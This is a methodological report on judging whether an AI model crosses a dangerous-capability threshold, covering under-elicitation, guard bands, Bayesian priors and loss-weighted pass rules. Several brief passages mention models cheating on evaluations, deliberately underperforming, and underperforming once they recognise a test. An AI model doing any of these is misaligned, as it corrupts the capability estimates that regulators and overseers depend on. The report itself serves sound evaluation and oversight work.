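The plan of 135 tasks limits false passes only if the testers get the model to do its best, and they often don't. A vague prompt, a missing tool, a small token budget or a refusal to answer can each make the model fail a task it could solve. The model can also fail because the testers didn't fine-tune it (train it further on similar tasks), even though an attacker could. These forms of under-elicitation mostly lower the score, because a badly run test can easily withhold something the model needs but rarely gives it an ability it lacks. A model might also deliberately underperform, which would lower the score further. Scores can be too high as well, mainly because the model cheated, which METR had to deal with when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, or because it saw the answers in training.

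OIML's JCGM 106 assumes that testers have already corrected for known effects like these, so a guard band based only on sampling error is too narrow.

### How large the shortfall can be

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026 its organisers tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

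Those two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting in both harnesses, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, a gap of 36 percentage points. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $17,000 compared with $26,000, so a large testing budget does not guarantee good elicitation.

OpenAI had noticed the problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI ran this comparison itself and stood to benefit from the higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support its explanation.

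ARC Prize continues to report Standard scores because a shared, minimal harness allows a fair comparison between developers. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how press coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. For a capability threshold, though, the Provider Adapter score is usually more relevant, because OpenAI offers both features to customers and an attacker could use them too.

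A 36-point gap on puzzle games does not predict the gap on a cyber test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied a wider range of tasks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). AISI gave six models much larger token budgets than published tests usually allow, and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain between the usual budget and the largest budget tested. Where the usual budget is a range, the table uses the top of it.

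| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

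The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks. The gains in software engineering were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. The usual budget for HealthBench was small, but the gain there was still close to zero, so a correction that suits one test may be wrong for another.

Some of these gains also exceed what an attacker could achieve. In half the runs, the software told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The feedback is realistic for writing exploits, because an attacker can run an exploit to see whether it works. But an attacker following a model's plan for a laboratory procedure has no such feedback, so including the extra 7 points would overcorrect in that case.

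Cyber tests are more sensitive to the budget. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the most capable models' time horizon at an 80% success rate from roughly 2 hours to 14. Under a policy with an 8-hour limit, such a model would pass on the smaller budget and fail on the larger one. The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. In May, AISI gave the longest task in this set as 12 hours, so 14 hours is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks.

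Better software around a model does not always improve its test results. METR (2026) measured the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 using its own default scaffolds and using Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their models. Neither tool appeared to outperform the defaults. Older work had suggested larger differences. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's 2024 finding that, on some tasks, elicitation made much more difference than the model version. Recent evidence about refusals and fine-tuning is scarcer, but *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) used a proxy for dangerous capability and found that the gap between safeguarded and unsafeguarded versions widened with model size in two families of open models.

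### Three ways to allow for it

In the invented example, the model solved 14 of 100 tasks, and the threshold is 20%. Suppose the testers think their test understated the model's true success rate by between 0 and 10 percentage points, and have no reason to favor any value in that range.

They could correct the estimate. The average shortfall is 5 points, which moves the estimate from 14% to 19%. They don't know the exact shortfall, so the correction adds its own uncertainty. The standard deviation of a uniform distribution is its width divided by √12, or 2.9 points here. Combining this with the 3.5 points due to chance gives

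u = √(3.5² + 2.9²) ≈ 4.5 points

The correction lowers the probability that the true rate is below the 20% threshold from Φ((20 − 14)/3.5), or about 0.96, to Φ((20 − 19)/4.5), or about 0.59. Both figures use the normal approximation and assume that the testers knew little about the model beforehand. After the correction, the model is only slightly more likely to be below the threshold than above it.

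Running more tasks would hardly change this. Even if the model scored 14% on an unlimited number of tasks, its true rate would be below 20% only if the shortfall was less than 6 points, which has a probability of 0.6. Better elicitation would help more. If the testers supplied better tools, still measured 14%, and could then rule out a shortfall of more than 4 points, the probability that the true rate is below 20% would rise to about 0.86.

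The second approach keeps the measured score and extends its uncertainty interval on one side. Metrologists developed it for factories where correcting every reading is impractical. Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry (1997), in *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias*, strongly recommend correcting for bias when possible. In one of their examples, a factory's temperature varies between 20°C and 30°C, but the length of a part is defined at 20°C. The warmth makes the measured length too high, by an amount that the inspector knows only as a range. Under-elicitation is similar, except that it makes the measured score too low.

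If s is the average shortfall, their method gives

upward allowance = 2u + s
downward allowance = 2u − s, or zero if that is negative

Here the allowances are 14 points upward and 4 downward, so a score of 14% has an interval from 10% to 28%. The corrected estimate of 19%, plus or minus 9 points, covers the same range. The two methods differ only if s is larger than 2u, and then only at the lower end of the interval. The lower end does not affect whether a model passes, so the choice between the methods is mostly about reporting. NIST's *Treatment of uncorrected bias* notes that a correction is hard to defend when nobody fully understands what causes the bias. This is often the case with AI tests. Keeping the raw score visible lets readers substitute their own allowance.

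Phillips and colleagues warn against treating a known bias as another source of uncertainty around the uncorrected score. In the invented example, doing so would centre the distribution on 14% and raise u to 6.7 points, giving a probability of about 0.81 that the model is below the threshold. The interval would be wider but still centred too low, as if the test were equally likely to overstate or understate the model's ability.

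The third approach adds the largest plausible shortfall in full. This raises the estimate to 24% and lowers the probability of being below the threshold to about 0.12. The next table compares the approaches. Its last column gives the highest score that would pass under guarded acceptance at 5%, using exact binomial calculations. For the first two corrections, the 5% limit applies to the average over all shortfalls from 0 to 10 points.

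| Treatment | 95% range for the true rate | Probability of being below 20% | Highest passing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance | 7% to 21% | 0.96 | 13 |
| Correct by the average shortfall | 10% to 28% | 0.59 | 7 |
| Extend the interval on one side | 10% to 28% | 0.59 | 7 |
| Add the largest shortfall | 17% to 31% | 0.12 | 4 |

The average shortfall can hide a larger one in a particular case. If the true shortfall is 10 points, a model exactly at the threshold will pass 88% of the time with an acceptance limit of 13, 21% with a limit of 7, and 2% with a limit of 4. A model whose true rate is 10%, tested with no shortfall, would pass equally often at each limit, because both models average 10 solved tasks out of 100. No acceptance limit can separate them, so testers can only protect the public from the first model by also failing the second, unless they improve the elicitation.

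Correcting by the average shortfall makes sense when the testers have evidence about which shortfalls are likely. The result depends on that evidence more than the formulas suggest. If small shortfalls are more likely than large ones, with the probability falling steadily to zero at 10 points, the average shortfall drops to 3.3 points and the probability of being below the threshold rises from 0.59 to 0.74. If testers can justify a maximum shortfall but can't say which values below it are more likely, adding the maximum is safer, at least if a false pass could do serious harm. Eurachem, a European network for analytical chemistry, also lists taking no action as an option for an uncorrected bias. For a capability threshold, that would let developers benefit from every weakness in their own tests.

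### Estimating the shortfall

Chemists have a similar problem when they extract a pesticide from food, because some of the pesticide stays behind. They can estimate the loss by adding a known amount of pesticide to a sample and measuring how much they recover. AI testers can't add a known amount of capability to a model, so they need less direct methods.

One is to increase the effort until the score stops rising. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining growth by comparing the score y at the largest budget B with the score at half that budget:

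growth per tenfold increase = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

By one definition, growth is weak if the last doubling of tokens added less than 0.3 points. By this measure, all ten models on AISI's set of short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores were lower bounds on what they could do.

A small test can falsely suggest a plateau. Suppose doubling the budget adds 1 point, which is well above the cutoff. In 100 single attempts, testers would see no additional successes 37% of the time, so they need enough repeated attempts to measure the growth. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports an average cost of about $10 for an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that rate, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost around $5,000. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget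 rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI and Irregular also suggest finding the budget at which the cost per success is lowest. This is a sensible way to avoid wasting money, but an attacker who needs only one success might accept a higher cost. So a threshold test should use the largest budget the attacker could afford.

Even a real plateau applies only to the type of effort that the testers increased. With the Standard harness, Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 54.8%, 59.3% and 62.7% at the next three settings. Changing the harness raised the score to nearly 100%, although those shrinking gains might have suggested a ceiling in the high sixties. Testers therefore need to vary the tools, prompts and memory as well as the budget.

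A second team is more likely to notice what the first one missed, provided it doesn't start from the first team's setup. The testers' incentives matter too. OpenAI investigated its low ARC-AGI-3 scores because they made its models look weak. In a test for a dangerous capability, a low score helps the developer, so it has less reason to be suspicious. A policy of hiring outsiders whose stated task is to raise the score could counteract this.

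Taking the better of two teams' results slightly overstates what the model can do. If both setups are equally good and each team runs 100 tasks, the higher score will be about 2 points above the model's average through luck. To avoid this, the teams can choose the better setup on practice tasks, then use it for the official test on new ones.

The third source of evidence is what people later get the same model to do, which the Code's safety margin already has to reflect. The developer should count only gains from tools and techniques within the threshold's definition, because a gain from a later invention may not mean the original test was wrong.

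Past shortfalls can also be a poor guide to future ones. In AISI's cyber tests, newer models generally gained more from larger token budgets, so an allowance based on older models might be too small. But McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget between several independent runs helped newer models less than older ones on all five benchmarks in the table. A record of past shortfalls is more useful if it shows which changes produced the gains.

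### What the EU's Code requires

For the full risk assessment that developers must complete before release, Appendix 3 of the European Commission's Code of Practice requires at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise under-elicitation and deliberate underperformance by the model. Examples include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adapting the computing budget, rate limits, scaffolds and tools. At a minimum, developers must match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors and the conditions in which the developers expect people to use the model.

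Under the appendix, evaluators also need adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. They need enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower the score. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Lighter tests during development don't have to meet these standards, so a low score on one may understate the model's ability by more than a full evaluation would.

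These requirements concern effort, and a developer can meet them all without knowing how many points it has missed. Elicitation that is state of the art in June may look poor by September, as happened on ARC-AGI-3. The Code's safety margin has to cover any remaining shortfall, so developers should publish an estimate of that shortfall next to the score. The comparison with misuse actors is probably the most useful part of the appendix, because it limits how much capability the testers have to look for.

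### Whether any model could still pass

A developer might object that testers can always imagine a better prompt or a larger budget, so no model could pass if the correction had no limit. The arithmetic partly supports this objection. On a test with 100 tasks and a 20% threshold, even a model that solved nothing would fail if the largest shortfall was added in full and was more than about 17 points. If testers added the 36-point gap on ARC-AGI-3 to every test's results, no model could pass this one.

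However, the shortfall on one test is weak evidence about the shortfall on another. The harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 25 points and Astra's by 36, while extra tokens added almost nothing on HealthBench. Testers should estimate the shortfall for the specific model and tasks they are testing. A model that solves nothing with good tools at either 5 million or 50 million tokens probably has a much smaller shortfall than one whose score is still rising with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues observed something similar on the simulated 32-step cyberattack. The score of Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model they tested on it, levelled off within the tested range, apparently because the model had reached the limit of its ability.

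The threshold's definition also has to limit the token budget. Suppose the invented model gains 1 point each time its budget doubles, consistent with AISI's finding that success rates on its cyber tasks rise roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Going from 14% to 20% would take six doublings, or 64 times the budget. If the model started at 50 million tokens and costs rose in proportion, AISI's average of $10 per attempt would become about $640. Under a policy concerned with organised criminals, that should count as affordable, and the model should fail. If the policy limits the attacker to $100 per attempt, the budget covers just over three doublings, and the estimate stops at about 17%. The estimate would still need separate allowances for chance variation and other sources of under-elicitation, but it would no longer need an open-ended allowance for the token budget.

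A pass on these terms needs an expiry date. If the price of tokens halves, the same $100 pays for another doubling of the token budget, and a new harness could make the calculation obsolete. The developer would then have to test again, even though the model hadn't changed.

The objection remains strong when the threshold covers attackers with almost unlimited resources, such as national intelligence agencies. Testers can't match their budgets or know their methods, so a low score alone may never justify a pass. The policy should acknowledge this in advance and either specify what other evidence could justify a pass or keep the safeguards in place.

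## Using prior knowledge to find the probability that a model is below the threshold

When a score cannot justify a pass by itself, testers often have other evidence, such as how the model's predecessor performed. Guarded acceptance does not use this evidence, and it does not give the probability that the model just tested is below the threshold, which metrologists call the *conformance probability*. To calculate that probability, testers need a *prior*, which states how plausible each possible true rate was before the test. Most of the calculations below assume that the test brought out everything the model can do, so the score differs from the true rate only by chance.

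### From a score to a probability

Suppose the invented model's true success rate could only be 10% or 20%. A model at 10% would solve exactly 14 of 100 tasks 5.1% of the time, and a model at 20% would do so 3.4% of the time. The score is therefore about 1.5 times as likely if the rate is 10%. If the testers had thought the two rates equally likely, they should now put the probability of 10% at about 60%. If they had been 90% sure that the rate was 20%, the same score should bring them to only about 15%.

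Bayes' theorem does this for every possible rate at once:

belief in p after the test = C × (belief in p before the test) × (probability of the observed score if the true rate is p)

C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The conformance probability is the share of the resulting distribution that lies on the permitted side of the threshold. If that distribution is normal, with best estimate y and standard uncertainty u, OIML gives the formula for an upper limit T as

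conformance probability = Φ((T − y)/u)

This formula gave the 0.96 calculated earlier for a score of 14% with no allowance for under-elicitation. It used no information about the model except the score.

The beta distribution suits success counts better, because it covers only rates between 0 and 100%. A beta prior has two numbers, a and b, which work like a record of earlier trials with a successes and b failures. After s successes in n new trials, the testers add the new counts to the old:

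prior Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + s, b + n − s)

The conformance probability is the share of this new distribution below T, which a spreadsheet's beta function can calculate. A *flat prior*, under which every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible, has a = b = 1. A score of 14 out of 100 changes it to Beta(15, 87), and the probability that the model is below 20% is about 0.93. If the testers had instead expected a rate near 20%, with as much confidence as 100 trials would justify, their prior would be Beta(20, 80). The same score would change it to Beta(34, 166), and the probability would be about 0.87.

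The flat prior gives a 7% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. This is easy to confuse with the 8% chance that a model at the threshold would score 14 or lower, but only the 7% figure depends on the prior. It rises to 13% under the second prior, while the 8% figure stays the same.

A flat prior is also less neutral than it sounds, because before the test it gives the model an 80% probability of being over the threshold. This adds little caution, since most of the 80% is on rates such as 40% or 70%, which a score of 14 rules out. The prior centred on 20% starts with roughly even odds but gives a higher probability after the test that the model is over the threshold. This is because it puts more weight on rates just above the threshold, which 100 tasks can't easily exclude.

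### One item and the average item

The resistor factory at the start of this report shows how much a prior can change the meaning of a measurement. The specification allows a resistance within 0.2 ohms of 1,500 ohms. The resistors the machine makes have a standard deviation of 0.12 ohms, so 90% of them conform. The ohmmeter has a standard uncertainty of 0.04 ohms, and the inspector accepts readings within 0.18 ohms of 1,500 ohms.

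An inspector measures a resistor at 1,500.21 ohms, just outside the specification. Based on the ohmmeter reading alone, the resistor has a 40% chance of conforming. But the inspector also knows that the machine makes far more resistors near 1,500 ohms than near the limit, so it is more likely that the resistor conforms and the reading is too high. OIML's formula for combining two normal distributions averages the prior estimate and the reading, weighting each by 1/u², where u is its standard uncertainty. The combined estimate is 1,500.19 ohms, with a 61% chance of conforming. The inspector still rejects the resistor because the decision rule is based on the reading.

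The same inspection results would imply different probabilities if the machine were worn and half of its resistors were defective. For simplicity, this assumes that the inspection passes the same percentage of good resistors as before, and the same percentage of bad ones. About 10% of the accepted resistors would be defective, up from about 1%, and only 8% of the rejected ones would be good, down from 44%.

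Metrologists distinguish the risk of a false pass for one measured item from the average risk over many items. The risk for one item is 1 minus its conformance probability, given its reading. The average risk applies to an item that the inspector has not yet measured, so *GUM-LPU uncertainty evaluation* (Greenwood, Bosnjakovic and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a risk about future measurements. The two can differ widely. A resistor accepted with a reading of 1,500.18 ohms has a 16% chance of being defective, though the average for accepted resistors is about 1%.

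A low average risk can also come more from the factory making few faulty items than from the test catching them. In another of OIML's examples, a manufacturer wants no more than 0.1% of its ball bearings to be faulty and still pass. A guard band of 0.65U is enough because only 4.2% of the bearings are faulty. A bearing exactly at the tolerance limit would still pass about 10% of the time. An AI developer using the same guard band could expect a model at the threshold to pass about as often, but it would have no production record to support the 0.1% figure.

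### Where a prior for a new model comes from

The obvious source of prior knowledge about a model is its predecessors. Factories use earlier items in the same way, but OIML's method assumes a stable process, in which the average and spread stay roughly constant over time. OIML also notes that describing a process by a histogram of past items usually takes a large sample. AI developers have only a handful of earlier models, and each was meant to be better than the last.

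Averaging past models' success rates makes the prior too low when capability is rising, and the error is larger when the rise is faster. Suppose three earlier models had true success rates of 2%, 4% and 8% on the invented test. Their average is 4.7% and their standard deviation is 2.5 points, so a factory-style prior would put the 20% threshold about six standard deviations away. Combining this prior with the new model's score of 14% would lower the estimate to about 8% and make a pass look virtually certain. But the rate doubled with each model. Another doubling would bring it to 16%, and an increase of two and a half times would bring it to the threshold.

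A prior based on the trend avoids this mistake. In the example, the developer could centre the prior on 16%, with a 95% probability that the new model is between half and double that. The model would then have about a one in four chance of being over the threshold before any testing. But the prior has to be wide enough to allow for a change in the trend. Anterola and colleagues, cited earlier, estimated that Claude Mythos Preview advanced at 2.66 to 3.29 times the previous rate, so a forecast from the old trend would have been too low.

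Related benchmarks are another source of prior knowledge, and they can mislead in the opposite direction. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%, after adjustment. The best evidence so far suggests a much smaller effect in the laboratory, so a threefold improvement would have been a reasonable prior for laboratory work, but probably too high.

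### Turning a published trial into a probability

That evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised trial run between June and August 2025. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks, which used harmless materials and together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half of the participants had only the internet, and the other half also had leading language models with their safety classifiers switched off.

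Four of 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of 76 without. So few successes give little evidence either way about the models' effect. After the trial, Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a Bayesian model that pooled results from all five tasks. They estimated that language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

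Suppose a policy had set its threshold at a doubling of novices' success rate. To find the probability that the true uplift is above 2, treat the logarithm of the uplift as normally distributed, which is a common choice for ratios:

centre = (ln 0.74 + ln 2.62)/2 ≈ 0.331
u = (ln 2.62 − ln 0.74)/(2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.323
probability of more than 2 = 1 − Φ((ln 2 − 0.331)/0.323) ≈ 0.13

The conformance probability is therefore about 87%. The same method gives an 85% probability that the uplift is above 1, close to the published model's 85.5%, so the lognormal distribution is a fair approximation. Under a policy that required 95% confidence, this result would not have passed for any threshold below an uplift of about 2.4, even though "no significant difference" might have sounded like a pass.

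The answer also depends on whether the threshold concerns uplift on the tasks tested or on a typical task. For the three core tasks in the trial, the estimated uplift was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The chance that this uplift is above 2 is about 7%. The chance for a typical task is higher, partly because it accounts for tasks that nobody tested.

Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters expected much more uplift than the trial found. They predicted completion rates of 12% without language models and 27% with them, an uplift factor of 2.25. If a policy had based its prior on these predictions, its starting estimate of uplift for that generation of models would have been far too high.

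These results don't measure the uplift from a model released in 2026. Participants began with models from the Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 generation and received GPT-5 only in the last weeks. Four in ten participants with language models never uploaded an image, and more practised users might have got more help. The trial also did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case for leading models, or the effect of adding tools that automate laboratory work.

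Testers can still use the trial to form a prior for a newer model if they shift and widen its distribution of uplift. Suppose they think a newer model multiplies the 2025 uplift by about 1.3, with a 95% range from 0.7 to 2.3. The probability of an uplift above 2 then rises from 13% to about 41%. Basing a policy on the 13% would amount to assuming that the multiplier is exactly 1. The multiplier of 1.3 is invented, and most multipliers used in practice would be too until somebody repeats the trial.

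### How far one result can move belief

A prior matters less when the evidence is strong, and Kaur offers a way to calculate how strong a single result can be. The *evidential ceiling* of an evaluation is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between two hypotheses, within a fixed testing budget. If a model produces no harmful responses to n prompts, the odds that its harm rate is the lower of two candidate rates, and not the higher one, rise by a factor of

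[(1 − lower rate)/(1 − higher rate)]ⁿ

Zero occurrences in 520 prompts would be about 14 times as likely at a true rate of 0.5% as at 1%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would become 93% confident in the lower one. With rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3, and confidence in the lower rate would rise from 50% to 56%. Zero is already the most reassuring result possible from those 520 prompts, so reading the same responses more carefully would not help.

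The prior determines how large a factor the testers need. To reach 95% confidence in the 0.5% rate from even odds, they need a factor of 19, which takes 585 prompts without a harmful response. They would need 310 if they started out 80% confident and 860 if they started out 20% confident.

Kaur's calculation also implies that one harmful response in 520 prompts would still favour the 0.5% rate over the 1% rate, by a factor of about 7, because a model at 1% should produce about five. If the candidate rates were 0.05% and 0.1%, one harmful response would favour the higher rate, and more strongly than no harmful responses would favour the lower one. These factors compare only the two candidate rates. If the question is whether the model can do something at all, a single confirmed example can settle it.

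Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence per trial than a list of prompts. If a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of models over the threshold and 10% of those below it, one failed campaign changes the odds by a factor of 9 in favour of the model being below. If it would instead succeed against 85% of the models below, a failure changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Reporting only the 90% rate would make the two campaigns look equally informative. These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to get. Kaur recommends measuring the success rate for models over the threshold on a model already known to have the capability, and notes that very few laboratories publish such a figure. Even that figure would be too optimistic for a model that recognises the test and underperforms.

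### Who chooses the prior

The most serious objection to using conformance probabilities in a policy is that a developer can choose a prior that lets its model pass, and that prior need not be extreme. The table shows the results of applying four priors to the invented test, where a model passes if it has at least a 95% probability of being below 20%.

| Prior | Probability of being below 20% before the test | Probability after a score of 14 | Highest passing score | Chance that a model at exactly 20% passes |
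|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.20 | 0.93 | 13 | 4.7% |
| Centred on 10%, worth 20 trials | 0.92 | 0.98 | 15 | 12.9% |
| Centred on 20%, worth 100 trials | 0.52 | 0.87 | 11 | 1.3% |
| Centred on 25%, worth 100 trials | 0.12 | 0.58 | 6 | Under 0.1% |

The second prior carries only as much weight as 20 trials, and a developer could easily defend it by pointing to a weaker predecessor. Yet it changes the result from a fail to a pass, and it nearly triples the false-pass probability for a model at the threshold compared with the flat prior.

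A regulator could remove the freedom to choose a prior by fixing one before testing. A prior centred on the threshold would suit a policy that makes developers prove their case, since it favours neither a pass nor a fail. It would be unfair to the developer of a small model that nobody expects to come near the threshold, but such a model should score low enough to pass anyway. Because capability is rising, the regulator would have to review the prior regularly, and it would need developers' unpublished results to do this well.

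Alternatively, the developer could report the conformance probability under several priors agreed in advance. Here it ranges from 0.58 to 0.98, so readers can see that the verdict depends on assumptions made before the test. More tasks would narrow the range. If the model solved 56 of 400 tasks, which is also 14%, all four priors would give at least 0.98. More tasks would not narrow a disagreement about under-elicitation, because the assumed size of the shortfall is itself a prior.

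The third possibility is to keep priors out of the verdict. The exact binomial limit of 13 keeps the false-pass probability at the threshold below 5%, whatever anyone believed beforehand. An upper confidence bound has the same advantage. For 14 out of 100, the one-sided 95% bound is about 21%, so the model does not pass. Kaur points out that a developer can report such a bound from any number of trials. For instance, if none of 520 prompts produces a harmful response, the upper bound is 0.57%. But these guarantees describe how the test would perform over many repetitions, so a company's board can't learn from them how likely it is that this particular model is dangerous.

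A policy can use both the exact binomial limit and the regulator's prior by letting the prior count only against a pass. A model would have to meet the limit and also reach the required conformance probability under the prior. If the trend suggested that a new model was probably over the threshold, a score of 13 would no longer be enough, but weak results from earlier models could never raise the limit above 13. Developers with a long record of weak models would gain nothing from that record, but they don't lose much when each release is supposed to outperform the last. The required probability should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

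## Weighing the two errors and deciding whether to test further

In decision theory, the required probability that a model is below the threshold depends on how bad each error would be. A fixed 95% requirement applies the same standard to a model that might help with petty fraud and one that might help start a pandemic.

### The expected-loss rule

Let q be the probability, after the test, that the model is over the threshold. Passing the model is a mistake with probability q, so the expected loss from passing it is q × L(false pass), where L is the loss from that mistake. The expected loss from failing it is (1 − q) × L(false fail). Passing is the better choice when the first figure is smaller, which rearranges to

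pass only if q < L(false fail) / (L(false fail) + L(false pass))

*Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) derives the same rule for factories that have to approve a production process from a small sample. The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the losses. If a false pass is λ times as bad as a false fail, the cut-off is 1/(1 + λ).

| Loss ratio, false pass to false fail | Cut-off for q | Equivalent guard band | Highest passing score out of 100, flat prior |
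|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | None | 19 |
| 20 to 1 | 4.8% | 1.67u | 13 |
| 99 to 1 | 1% | 2.33u | 10 |

With the flat prior from the previous section, the invented model's score of 14 gives a q of 7.4%. If a false fail is a loss of 1 unit and a false pass is a loss of 20, passing the model has an expected loss of 20 × 0.074, or about 1.5 units, and failing it has an expected loss of 0.93, so the model fails. It would pass if a false pass were less than about 12.5 times as bad as a false fail.

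### The loss ratio behind every guard band

The third column of the table can also be read in reverse, to find the loss ratio that a guard band implies. A guard band of w caps the probability of being over the threshold at 1 − Φ(w/u), which implies a loss ratio of Φ(w/u) to 1 − Φ(w/u). The common 5% limit implies that a false pass is 19 times as bad as a false fail. The older guard band of 2u implies that it is 43 times as bad, and simple acceptance implies that the two errors are equally bad. Guarded rejection at 5% implies that a false fail is 19 times as bad as a false pass. The police who wanted to be 99.9% sure before issuing a speeding ticket were in effect treating a wrongful ticket as 999 times as bad as letting a speeder go.

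These conversions assume that the testers knew little about the item beforehand. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) accordingly describes guard bands as implicit approximations to a rule based on costs. A policymaker who adopts 5% because it is customary is still judging how serious one error is relative to the other.

### What goes into each loss

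The loss from a mistake is the extra cost compared with the right decision, which *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis* (2010) calls regret. Suppose a model over the threshold would do $20 million of harm without safeguards, and safeguards that cost $1 million would prevent all of it. A false pass loses $19 million, because the right decision would still have cost $1 million. A false fail loses the $1 million spent on unnecessary safeguards. Failing the model therefore has the lower expected loss when the probability that it is over the threshold is above a cut-off of 1/(1 + 19), or 5%.

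The calculation is simpler when the cautious option costs the same whether or not it was needed. *Bayesian Control for Concentrating Mixed Nuclear Waste* (2013) considers a controller who can either accept a sample of waste as clean or divert it for treatment and long-term storage. The controller should divert the sample if the probability of contamination is higher than the cost of diverting divided by the loss from missing a contaminated sample. In the AI example, that ratio is 1/20, or 5%, as before.

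If the safeguards would prevent only half of the harm, the shortcut gives 10%. This would perversely make it easier for a developer with weak safeguards to pass. The calculation should therefore use the best available response to a fail, including holding the model back, and not just the developer's existing safeguards.

The harm from a false pass also depends on whether anyone can reverse the release. Suppose the harm is $10 million a month. If the developer offers the model through an API and adds safeguards after two months, the total is $20 million. If it publishes the model's parameters and people misuse them for five years, the total is $600 million. If safeguards still cost $1 million, the cut-off falls from 5% to about 0.17%, so the same score could justify releasing the model through an API but not publishing its parameters.

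Besides leading to safeguards and possibly delay, a false fail can prevent people from using the AI model for protective work, such as finding and fixing software flaws. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a game-theoretic model of cyber attackers and defenders to compare public release with early release to defenders alone. In that game-theoretic model, society gains when defenders have better AI than attackers, but better AI on both sides is not enough. Attackers can prepare an exploit sooner than defenders can ship a fix. If this is right, a fail that still lets vetted defenders use the AI model would preserve much of its protective value. The result concerns software flaws and may not hold for medical research.

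When there are more than two options, testers can calculate the expected loss of each and choose the option with the lowest. Anterola and colleagues used their estimates of expected cyber harm to compare several forms of release for the most advanced models as of June 2026. Only internal use clearly fell within their acceptable range. Access for trusted customers might also qualify, but only if independent audits showed that the safeguards reduced exposure enough. These results depend on the rough inputs described earlier.

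Whoever makes the calculation also has to count harm to other people. If a developer expects to bear only a twentieth of the harm from a false pass, it will treat a true ratio of 20 to 1 as 1 to 1, and its cut-off will rise from 4.8% to 50%. Partly for this reason, Koessler and colleagues would ideally have regulators define the acceptable level of risk.

### When nobody can estimate the loss from a false pass

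There is little data on past AI disasters. Koessler and colleagues point out that the relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. There may also be harms that nobody has thought of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, cannot rule these out and may give a false sense of safety.

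Testers can often avoid estimating the loss from each error by calculating how many times worse a false pass would have to be than a false fail for the verdict to change. For a score of 14, this break-even ratio is about 12.5. Testers can tell that a false pass on a biological weapons threshold is more than 12.5 times as bad as a false fail without knowing whether it is 1,000 or 100,000 times as bad. The method helps less when the actual ratio is close to the break-even ratio, as it might be for some kinds of fraud.

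Regulators can also weigh large accidents more heavily. The Dutch nuclear industry limits the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 people to 1 in 100,000. For an accident that kills 100, the limit is 1 in 10 million. The limit is 100 times lower for ten times as many deaths, so each death counts for more in a large accident than in a small one.

The expected-loss rule doesn't work if the loss may be unbounded, because the cut-off falls towards zero as the ratio grows. Under the flat prior, even a model that solved none of the 100 tasks would have about a 1 in 6 billion chance of being over the threshold. The real chance would be much higher, since the test might be faulty.

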